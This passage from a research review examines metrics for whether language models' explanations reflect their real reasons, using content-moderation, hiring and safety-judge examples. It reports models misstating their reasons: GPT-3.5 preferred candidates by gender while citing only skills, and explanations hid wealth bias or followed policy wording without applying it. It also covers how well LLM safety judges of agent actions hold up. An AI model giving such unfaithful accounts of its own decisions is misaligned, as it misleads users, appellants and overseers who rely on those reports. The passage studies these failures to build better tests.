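| Correlation between a word's importance and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of words to delete before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest averages, and Chan and colleagues recommend using both. These two erasure scores were only slightly ahead of monotonicity, though, which did best in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. The erasure scores had a clearer advantage in needing far fewer runs. The metric that tests whether deleting a single word changes the decision did badly because it rarely does, so the real and random explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

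The choice of attribution methods may have favoured the erasure scores. One of the six variants, word omission, measures a word's importance by how much confidence falls when that word is deleted, which is the comprehensiveness of a single word. Four of the others use gradients, so this overlap cannot explain the whole result.

The figures also depend heavily on the experiment. In Zhao and Aletras's tests, the diagnosticity of both original scores was below 40%. Zhao and Aletras used different attribution methods, which did not include LIME or word omission, and the texts in two of their four datasets averaged more than 300 words. Comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than sufficiency in both studies, but a tester could not assume that either score's diagnosticity would be 75% in another experiment.

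A more basic limitation is that knowing an explanation beats a random one doesn't help a tester choose between two real ones. Suppose the policy also has a clause E about image sizes. Deleting it changes nothing, and when it is the only clause kept, confidence in "remove" is 0.35. Its comprehensiveness is 0 and its sufficiency is 0.55, so clauses A and B both beat it on both scores. If clause E is the random explanation, both scores have a diagnosticity of 100% on these pairs, yet they rank A and B in opposite orders.

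### Known reasons for free-text explanations

Random importance scores don't work for testing free-text explanations, because random words would not form a believable reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead create pairs of explanations by editing the facts stored in a model, and they call their version causal diagnosticity.

Suppose a researcher edits one copy of a model to encode that a musician plays the cello, and another copy to encode that she plays the flute. Asked whether she plays the violin, both copies answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because she plays the cello" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first. The cello and flute explanations are both fluent and support the same answer, which makes this a harder and more realistic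 test than a comparison with random scores.

Zaman and Srivastava compared metrics on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. Results varied across tasks and models. The metric that replaces the written reasoning with filler and measures the change in the answer did best overall. Metrics that give a score on a scale generally did better than yes-or-no metrics, but they could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

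The test depends on the edit working, because the supposedly faithful explanation may be wrong if the model's original belief about the musician still affects its answer. In these pairs, an explanation counts as faithful if it names the fact behind the answer. The pairs were not designed to show whether that fact was enough to support the answer without the model's other beliefs.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, establish the true reasons without editing the model, by designing tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. For example, an answer of 41 to 27 + 24 suggests that the model didn't carry the 1. If its written reasoning does carry the 1, that reasoning is probably unfaithful.

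They used this method to label 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most metrics performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best one ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A different metric did best on individual steps, at 59%. Neither metric did well in both settings. These results concern chains of thought, so they do not directly measure how well comprehensiveness and sufficiency work on cited clauses.

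Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for using plausibility or importance as a substitute for faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures something close to importance. In their view, a written step could affect the answer without describing a computation that the model performed. This is a disagreement about what faithfulness means, and Shanklin and colleagues tried to rule out that kind of disagreement for the metrics they studied.

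### Measurement error or a different question

The two views differ over what a disagreement between metrics means. If the metrics measure the same property, at least one of them is wrong, and researchers should look for the more accurate one. If they measure different properties, both can be right, and the tester has to decide which property matters.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics to written explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model, and on 48% on average. If both measured the same property, one of them would be wrong each time they disagreed, so at least one would be wrong on 24% or more of the questions on average. The same metric accepted the explanation in about two thirds of the disagreements. Part of the disagreement may therefore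 come from that metric having a more lenient threshold, which would be easier to fix than a difference in what the metrics measure.

Sun and colleagues designed a way to test whether different metrics measure the same property. They sample several chains of thought for each question, rank them by one metric and train the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Then they score the trained model on the other metrics. If all the metrics measured the same property accurately, training on one should also improve the rest. In a thesis that includes this work, Sun concludes that current metrics capture different notions of faithfulness, and recommends spending less effort on finding a universal score and more on establishing what each metric measures, where it fails and when to use it. However, if training on one metric doesn't improve another, that isn't conclusive by itself, because one of the two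 could be mostly noise.

To help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, a tester can ask whether each would remain if the measurements were perfect. In the earlier example of a damaged policy, most of the difference between plain deletion and the tidier edits would disappear if the tester could isolate the effect of the ban, so it is measurement error. The disagreement over clauses A and B would remain, because the model really does keep the post without B and remove it with A alone.

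The two views are therefore compatible if the tester applies them in the right order. A tester who wants to know whether a decision depended on a clause should first choose metrics that test dependence, because diagnosticity cannot show that dependence was the right thing to test. The tester can then use diagnosticity to compare those metrics.

The idea that metrics measure different things can also be abused. A company whose citations fail the deletion test could reply that they were only meant to show support. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting and justifying each choice in an evaluation so that others can examine it. This would be a stronger safeguard if the company had to state what its citations are meant to show before anyone ran the test.

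### What "because of rule A" claims

Suppose the website tells the user, "We removed this because of rule A." If this is a claim of dependence, it means that the post would have stayed up without clause A. That is false, because the model's confidence in "remove" is still 0.80 without the clause. The statement is true as a claim of support, meaning that clause A is enough to justify removal, since confidence is 0.85 with clause A alone.

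If the notice is supposed to tell the user which rule the post broke, the claim of support is the natural reading. Clause B would make no sense as an answer despite its high comprehensiveness, because it bans nothing.

A user who wants to appeal needs to know what would change the decision. Because the notice names only clause A, the user may argue that the sketch was not harassment, but winning that argument would achieve little while clause D still bans insults. A better argument would be that the exemption for satire applies because the neighbour is the town's mayor and therefore not a private individual, but the user couldn't learn this from the notice.

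The website's policy team might read the citation for a different reason. If they are considering repealing clause A, they need to know whether decisions depend on it. For this post, comprehensiveness is 0.10, so repealing the clause would probably not change the decision.

The website could also cite both clauses, saying that the post is harassment under clause A and that clause B prevents the exemption for satire from applying. A tester can treat the two clauses as a single rationale. Deleting both might lower confidence to 0.28, because the exemption would then protect the post from clause D. Keeping only those two might leave it at 0.87. Comprehensiveness would be 0.62 and sufficiency 0.03, so the longer citation would do well on both tests.

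## The view that written explanations need tests of meaning

A tester can erase clauses A and B because each is a separate piece of text. But a model may explain in its own words why it removed the post: "This sketch humiliates a private person in front of the neighbours." The word "humiliates" appears in neither the policy nor the post, so the tester has nothing to delete. Several researchers have therefore developed tests based on what a free-text explanation means rather than which words it shares with the input.

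### Why deletion fails

Deleting the words closest to the stated reason doesn't solve the problem. The humiliation may come from the sketch as a whole, in which case deleting one mocking adjective won't remove it, and deleting the whole sketch leaves nothing to moderate. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that written explanations can also mention background knowledge that the model used but the input doesn't contain. If a model removes a post because a number in it is an extremist code, deleting the number doesn't remove what the model learned about the code in training.

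The sufficiency test has a different problem with free-text explanations. The model can classify a highlighted passage alone because the passage is part of the post. A free-text explanation is a comment about the post, so a model given only the explanation would be moderating its own comment.

One alternative is to compare how much each part of the input influenced the answer with how much it influenced the explanation, as Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) do in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, look for a more general test because, they argue, these attribution comparisons never assess the text of the explanation. For example, the word "neighbour" could strongly influence both the decision and the explanation even if the model wrote that the neighbour's identity was irrelevant.

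Other researchers plant a known influence, such as a hint that a wrong answer to a sum is correct, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues note that this method detects only the influences that the tester chose in advance.

### Inputs that could have the same explanation

For highlighted words, sufficiency can mean that the model gives the same output across other inputs containing those words. Nguyen and colleagues extend this to any explanation by considering the other inputs that could have the same explanation. As a formula, an explanation is sufficient when

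p(output | original input) = Σ p(output | alternative input) × p(alternative input | explanation)

The right side is the model's average response to the alternative inputs, weighted by each input's probability given the explanation. If this average differs from the model's response to the original input, the explanation omits something that affected the output.

The weights depend on the input distribution, meaning how common each kind of input is. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output varies among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution and insufficient under another.

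Suppose a model explains a removal with "the post insults a private person". It puts 0.90 on "remove" for serious insults and 0.20 for friendly teasing, and this post is a serious insult. On a news site where every post that fits the explanation is a serious insult, the average is 0.90 and the explanation is sufficient. On a site for groups of friends, half of the matching posts might be teasing. The average there is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55, so the explanation is insufficient. It fails to mention that the insult was serious, which makes no difference on the news site. (The numbers are invented.)

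*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* gives a stricter definition, which requires the same decision for every possible input. This explanation would fail it on both sites. The definition removes the need to choose a distribution, but few short explanations could meet it.

Nobody has a list of all the inputs that could lead a model to write a given sentence, so Nguyen and colleagues have the model write some:

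1. Give the model the original input and record its output.
2. Ask the model to explain its output for that input.
3. Give the model the explanation and ask it to write alternative inputs that fit.
4. Submit each alternative input with the original task instructions.
5. Compare the outputs for the alternatives with the output for the original.

Nguyen and colleagues call the property this tests self-consistent sufficiency, and their score for it is SCSuff. The test favours the model, because the model itself decides which inputs its explanation covers, but they still found that explanations were generally insufficient. SCSuff agreed with tests that plant a known influence, where those applied. It correlated only weakly with a model's size, accuracy or spread of outputs, so better-performing models did not reliably write more sufficient explanations. The model's internal state at the final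 token predicted which explanations would score highest and lowest, so developers might eventually be able to flag poor explanations without generating alternative inputs.

In a related test, Madsen and colleagues asked chatbots to edit a text so that their own decision would reverse, then submitted the edited text in a new session. In their illustration, Llama 2 rejects a biology graduate for a senior software job, changes the degree to computer science, and accepts the edited résumé. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at writing edits that changed their own decisions. This doesn't contradict the SCSuff results, because an edit only has to change one thing that matters, whereas a sufficient explanation has to cover everything that would make a difference.

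Both tests rely on inputs that the model writes, which is a weakness. *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* reports that models usually changed much more than necessary when asked to reverse a decision. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse it, they usually changed too little. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models can exploit hidden patterns in synthetic inputs, for example by favoring their own writing. If a moderation model writes only blatant insults as alternatives, it will probably remove all of them, and its explanation will look better than it is.

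A vague explanation could also score well. If the model explains a removal with "this post breaks the rules", the alternative posts it writes will also break the rules, and it will probably remove them. A tester should therefore read the explanation for content as well as calculate its score.

### Scoring each cited factor

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) make models choose their reasons from a list, so that each reason corresponds to a part of the input that a tester can change. When models named factors in their own words, repeating the same question changed the wording of about 93% of the cited factors in one task and 86% in the other. When they chose from the list, about 24% of the cited factors changed in each task. Some of the changes in the models' own wording were only paraphrases, but a program can't easily match paraphrases to parts of the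 input.

They used two tasks:

- **Advisor recommendation.** The model matches an invented client with one of 13 financial advisors. Each of the 100 clients has 18 listed features, such as age, income and financial goals.
- **Prompt risk.** The model rates a prompt from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each of the 100 prompts combines an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity, personal data and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules (jailbreaks).

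In both tasks the model also names the three factors that influenced it most, in order. Pawar and colleagues then calculate two rates for each factor *f*:

necessity rate(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ 𝟙[ *M*(input with *f* changed) ≠ original output ]

sufficiency rate(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ 𝟙[ *M*(input with only *f* kept) = original output ]

*M* is the model's output, 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of valid answers from three runs. If changing a client's age leads to a different advisor in two of three runs, the necessity rate of age is 0.67. Higher is better for both rates, unlike the sufficiency score in ERASER. Neither rate requires access to the model's probabilities. In the sufficiency test, the list of advisors or the ordinary request stays in place.

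Four of the eight models were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The other four were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows averages across all eight. A rank correlation of 1 means the stated order matches the measured order, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| | Advisor recommendation | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity rate | 0.349 | 0.431 |
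| Rank correlation with sufficiency rate | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated order contains some information about influence, but too little for an auditor to rely on. The averages also hide large differences between models. In the prompt-risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

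The omission rates in the last two rows are harder to interpret. Each client has 15 uncited features, while a prompt usually has at most one uncited risk, so an advisor explanation has many more chances to fail. Chance can also produce omissions, because each factor gets only three runs. If the model picks a different advisor 2% of the time for no reason, the probability of at least one such change across 45 runs, three for each of 15 irrelevant features, is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. One such change would count as an omission whenever the weakest cited factor had a rate of zero.

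The models look better when whole sets of factors are compared. In the advisor task, the three cited factors had an average necessity rate of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited factors. Matching those uncited factors is a respectable result, since Pawar and colleagues chose them for their high scores. But the models also often left out of their explanations factors that mattered about as much as the ones they cited.

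Models were better at naming factors that matter in general than at naming the ones behind a particular decision. Across the 18 client features, citation frequency correlated strongly with average necessity rate (0.903). A model could produce this correlation by citing financial goals and age for most clients, whether or not those features decided the particular case.

The corresponding correlation was lower in the prompt-risk task (0.690). Models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. Pawar and colleagues suggest that models may emphasise categories that seem more critical. A moderation model could similarly cite the most serious-sounding rule in its policy.

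More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of explanations that omitted a factor with a higher sufficiency rate fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily, with its correlation with necessity rising from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then falling to 0.353.

### Changing a factor or deleting it

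In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues tested necessity by replacing a feature with a very different value, such as the opposite end of the income scale. They considered this fairer than marking it "[UNKNOWN]", because missing information can itself affect a recommendation. In the prompt-risk task, they deleted the risky segment, leaving an ordinary request. They also compared different edits on Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The table gives average necessity rates for the factors the models ranked first, second and third.

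| Task and edit | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor: very different value | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.322 |
| Advisor: value marked unknown | 0.531 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| Prompt risk: same risk in other words | 0.311 | 0.331 | 0.307 |

Replacement had a larger effect than deletion, but the order was the same. As with a policy clause, replacing the client's income tests whether the model would choose differently for a poorer client, while deleting it tests whether the model needs that information.

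In the last row, which serves as a control, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky segment with another example of the same risk. The rating still changed in about 31% of runs, whichever factor they edited, compared with 70.6% when they replaced the first-ranked segment with a different kind of risk. Some of an edit's effect therefore comes from new wording or a slightly more or less severe example. A tester should measure this with a paraphrase before attributing the whole effect to the cited reason. Even a one-point change in the rating counts as a change, so this task is especially sensitive to small differences.

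### Comparing the effects of concepts with mentions of them

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues had models write free-form explanations and used a second language model, GPT-4o, to relate them to the input. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

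To do this systematically, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions of the question in which one concept is different or missing. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers per concept:

- **The causal effect** is how much the model's distribution of answers changes when the concept changes, averaged over the edits. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
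- **The explanation-implied effect** is the share of explanations, for the original and edited questions, that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is high when explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. Because each question has few concepts, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts and questions.

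Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets (0.75 and 0.50), ahead of GPT-4o (0.56 and 0.34) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.62 and 0.30). The ranking is uncertain because the estimates were imprecise. For example, GPT-3.5's score on the stereotype questions had a 90% credible interval of 0.42 to 1.00.

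The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must decide who is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
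| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, both models frequently chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that the mention of social identity, which the explanations did not give as a reason, had contributed to the refusal to choose, probably because of safety training.

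When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man who asked for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him, and never mentioned wealth as a reason. A tester who used only one kind of edit would have missed either this hidden bias or the hidden safety rule exposed by removing the concept. For the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because it is hard to say what a small change in a test result should mean.

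A single faithfulness score may not show how an explanation misleads. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-4o scored −0.34. GPT-3.5 did better because its answers depended on what the men were doing, and its explanations always mentioned this. But across the dataset, GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often, and Matton and colleagues think hiding bias may be more harmful than hiding a safety measure.

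*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a correlation measure similar to the one in *Walk the Talk?* is highly sensitive to how wordy the explanations are and to how the effects of the edits are distributed. If a model mentions every concept in every explanation, its mentions don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. The paper proposes an alternative, F-AUROC, which accounts for how well a model can trade brevity for completeness. The measure in *Walk the Talk?* probably has the same weakness, so a tester should look at the effects and mentions of individual concepts before comparing totals.

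### Inferring priorities from many decisions

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) infer a model's reasons from a pattern of choices. They had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

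For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ β*ₓ* *dₓ*

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *dₓ* is A's advantage over B on attribute *x*, from −2 to 2, and β*ₓ* is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. The inferred reason is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety 1.0. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B, so the regression predicts B and the inferred reason is safety.

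On 100 new problems, the regression matched 80.4% of the choices made by four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The attribute the models named matched the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time. When asked in a fresh session to score how decisive each attribute was, the same models did no better (61.3%). Models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. Freedman and Toni conclude that models behave as if they have stable priorities but can report them only partially.

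The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% overstates how often models misreported their reasons. The inferred reason always favours the predicted option, so when a model chose the other option, naming an attribute that favoured its choice could not count as a match. If models always named an attribute that favoured their choice, they agreed with the regression in about 76% of the cases where they chose the predicted option (0.610 / 0.804). Some of the remaining mismatches may be near ties, where naming the second most important attribute is hardly an error. But at most three attributes can favour an option, so naming one of those at random would produce a match at least a third of the time.

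### Variation between runs and sensitivity to wording

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests based on altered inputs are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. One reason is that answers and explanations both vary between runs. If a moderation model removes a post in eight runs out of ten, a single run with an edited input in which it keeps the post is almost no evidence that the edit mattered.

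More runs reduce this problem. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question. Researchers measured each prompt edit over 30 responses in Anthropic's CHIVE, an automated system that explains a model's behaviour by testing such edits. Pawar and colleagues used three runs at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's outputs less random. Repeating the unedited input the same number of times would show how often the output changes without any edit.

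Averaging over runs can't correct for sensitivity to wording, because a change of wording may shift every run in the same direction. Spacing, capital letters and a missing comma can all affect a model's answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to measure this sensitivity separately, as the paraphrase control in the prompt-risk task does. The wording of the request for an explanation matters too. Madsen and colleagues evaluated six prompt patterns and considered it a significant problem if even one produced unfaithful explanations, since ordinary users phrase questions in many ways. They also consider a failed test less informative than a passed one, because another prompt might have led the model to a faithful explanation.

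Asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which such requests affected accuracy. If a website normally asks its model only for a label, and an auditor asks for a label and reasons together, the reasons may be faithful to a decision that the deployed model would not have made. Nguyen and colleagues request the explanation in a separate prompt, which doesn't affect the decision, but the model then explains a decision it made in another run. The auditor can at least compare the labels with and without the request for reasons, and set aside posts on which they differ.

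These objections limit what one small experiment can show, but they don't rule out testing written explanations. In the nursing example, preferences followed gender across 100 trials of each version, which is hard to attribute to a stray comma or chance.

### Principles that appear nowhere in the input

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter raising one tenant's rent by 40% while the other tenants' rents stay the same. The chatbot declines, saying the increase would be "unfair". The prompt doesn't mention fairness, but a tester can still examine how the chatbot applies that principle.

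In a test of self-consistent sufficiency, the chatbot would write other requests that it could decline as unfair, and the tester would submit them. If the chatbot helped with half of them, "unfair" would be an incomplete explanation of the first refusal. If it declined them all, the explanation would be sufficient by the chatbot's own standard. Fairness might still not be the cause, because all the requests it wrote might also involve harm to a poor person.

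The necessity and sufficiency rates can't measure fairness directly, since they apply to factors in the input. When Pawar and colleagues compared cited and uncited factors, they assigned zero to any cited risk that was absent from the prompt. That makes sense for profanity, which a prompt either contains or doesn't. For a principle the model learned in training, a zero would come from the scoring rule and wouldn't show that the principle had no influence.

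The tester could instead edit the facts that make the request unfair, as Matton and colleagues edit concepts. If the chatbot writes the letter when every tenant faces the same increase, unequal treatment influenced the refusal. In the bake-sale question, the same kind of edit exposed the effect of a safety norm that was not in the prompt. But an edit shows which facts trigger a refusal, and the same facts can trigger one under several principles. The chatbot might have refused because of a rule against discrimination or a concern about legal risk.

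Freedman and Toni's method could test whether fairness is a general priority for the chatbot. They never specify in their prompts how much safety should count against efficacy, so the weights they recover come from the model. A tester could write hundreds of rent cases that vary the size of the increase, the landlord's costs, the tenant's income and whether everyone pays the same. A large weight on equal treatment in new cases would support the claim that the chatbot consistently prioritizes it, but wouldn't establish that equal treatment decided this refusal.

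## Evidence from decisions that quote a written policy

A written rule is easier to test than an unstated principle such as fairness, because a tester can delete, reword or reverse it in the prompt. Recent studies have made all of these edits, mostly to content moderation and safety policies. They rarely calculate comprehensiveness or sufficiency for the clause a model cited, but they show how much decisions change when a policy's text is edited, and what else can cause the same changes.

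Early studies of rule-governed decisions deleted parts of the case and left the rules unchanged. In *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues had people label social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlight the words that supported the label. They then used sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores to test which words their classifiers relied on. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports that the dataset has about 20,000 posts and that agreement among its three annotators was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, where 1 is perfect. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that normal posts have no highlights, so a decision to leave a post up has no human rationale to delete. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also computes sufficiency on this dataset, where the highlights cover about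 19% of the text. One of its versions keeps only the words that every annotator highlighted.

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis et al., 2021) uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its rationales are whole paragraphs of a case, and comprehensiveness is one of the training constraints. In both studies, deletion removes evidence about the case. The classifiers never received the definition of hate speech or the articles of the human rights convention, so these tests could not show which rule mattered.

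### Citations and policy parts in ModerationBench

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) put the rules in the prompt. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They assembled a policy of 177 rules: 11 definitions of labels such as "rude" and "threat", 88 rules from Bluesky's community guidelines, and 78 detailed rules about what each label covers and which exceptions apply.

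Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each made decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and were then asked in a follow-up message to explain each decision and quote the policy text behind it. Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the rules and Qwen 3.5 never quoted 47.5%, including 40.1% that neither model quoted.

Many of these rules were probably irrelevant to the posts. The posts came from nine categories of harmful content, such as nudity and threats, while the guidelines also cover spam, phishing, copyright and fake accounts. A rule can also influence a decision without being quoted, for example by excluding another label.

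The quotations themselves are weak evidence of influence. They came after the decision, so they could not have affected it. The models also had instructions to give only a justification, in the policy's language, and to leave out any alternatives they had considered.

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 quoted more similar rules when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they chose different labels (0.58). This would happen whether the models relied on the rules they quoted or chose a label first and then quoted its definition.

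Some of the disagreements between the models would make good erasure tests. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition of "rude", while Qwen 3.5 more often quoted the exceptions, one of which allows crude language that attacks nobody. If Qwen 3.5 relied on that exception, deleting it should make the model label more of these posts as rude. Reading the quotations is a poor substitute for this test. When two of the researchers judged which model's quotations better supported its own decision, their agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

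Majumdar and colleagues removed whole parts of the policy and compared four versions: the definitions alone, the definitions with the guidelines, the definitions with the detailed rules, and all three parts. Gemma 4 made the same decision about whether to flag a post under all four versions for 95% of 1,000 random posts, and Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%.

These figures do not show that the cited rules were unimportant. Every version kept the definitions, which the models quoted often and which may have been enough for most decisions. Removing the detailed rules also removes both bans and exceptions, whose effects can cancel out. The quotations came from decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the stability figures came from random posts. People judged only 2.7% of those random posts unsafe, and a model that never flagged anything would have a stability of 100%.

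Because violations are so rare, accuracy can improve a lot even when few decisions change. Majumdar and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed violations:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all violations)

Suppose 25 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and a model flags 17 of them along with 43 harmless posts. Its F1 is 34 / (60 + 25) = 0.40. If more detailed rules prevent 20 false alarms, F1 rises to 34 / (40 + 25) = 0.52, although only 2% of decisions change. These numbers are invented, but the final ones are close to Gemma 4's results with the full policy. In the experiment, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A tester who averages erasure effects over ordinary posts should therefore report the flagged posts separately.

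### When added definitions change the stated reasons

A model can adopt the language of a policy without applying it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride or affection. The study used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

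Chance and Chang gave models the task with and without definitions of the two uses, and asked for a label and a reason. They then measured which words were most distinctive of the reasons for each label. With the definitions in the prompt, the reasons for "reclaimed" centred on words such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", all of which appear in the definition of reclaimed use. Without the definitions, the reasons differed more from slur to slur, and for one slur they included "affectionately" and "playful".

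The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the prompt with definitions. It became the most distinctive word in the reasons for calling one of the slurs *derogatory*, and the second most distinctive for the other two. The models used the definitions' vocabulary whichever label they chose. An auditor therefore learns little when a model's explanation closely follows the wording of clause A.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify decisions more than how they make them. The comparison is loose because word frequencies and label changes have no common scale. The definitions also affected decisions. F1 rose for four systems and fell for two, Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed labels were more often wrong than right.

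The result for ShieldGemma, a moderation model that gives the probability of a violation, comes closest to an erasure test of a single clause. Chance and Chang amended its rules on hate speech to exempt reclaimed slurs. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model had been flagging too many reclaimed posts.

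Equivalently, deleting this exemption would raise the probability of a violation verdict by 0.13 on average for posts it covers. This alone does not show that the model applies the exemption, because the effect is nearly half as large for posts it does not cover. The clause seems to have made the model more lenient in general. A tester can check for this by deleting the same clause when the model judges posts that the clause should not cover.

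Some moderation models have no policy text to edit in this way. Chance and Chang found that they could not steer LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard with definitions, because neither system is designed to accept them. Majumdar and colleagues, however, replaced the built-in rules of a later version, Llama Guard 4, with Bluesky's. The model then flagged 7.5% of random posts, down from 11.5%, but it was still less accurate than the general-purpose model it was built from.

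### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

An erasure score is hard to interpret if a model also reacts to harmless changes in wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this in models that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then judge the actions safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect the verdict: changing the sentence structure, substituting words of equal force ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), and moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including scope, exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation.

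Models can also change their verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the resulting noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points, with the noise in the last column. A negative rate means the rewrite changed fewer verdicts than repetition did.

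| Model | New sentence structure | New words | Exceptions moved | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

The paper's summary gives 9.1% as the largest effect, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without the correction for noise, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost as sensitive to wording as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, even though variation between runs of the same prompt explains most of its changed verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five, showed no sensitivity to wording beyond noise.

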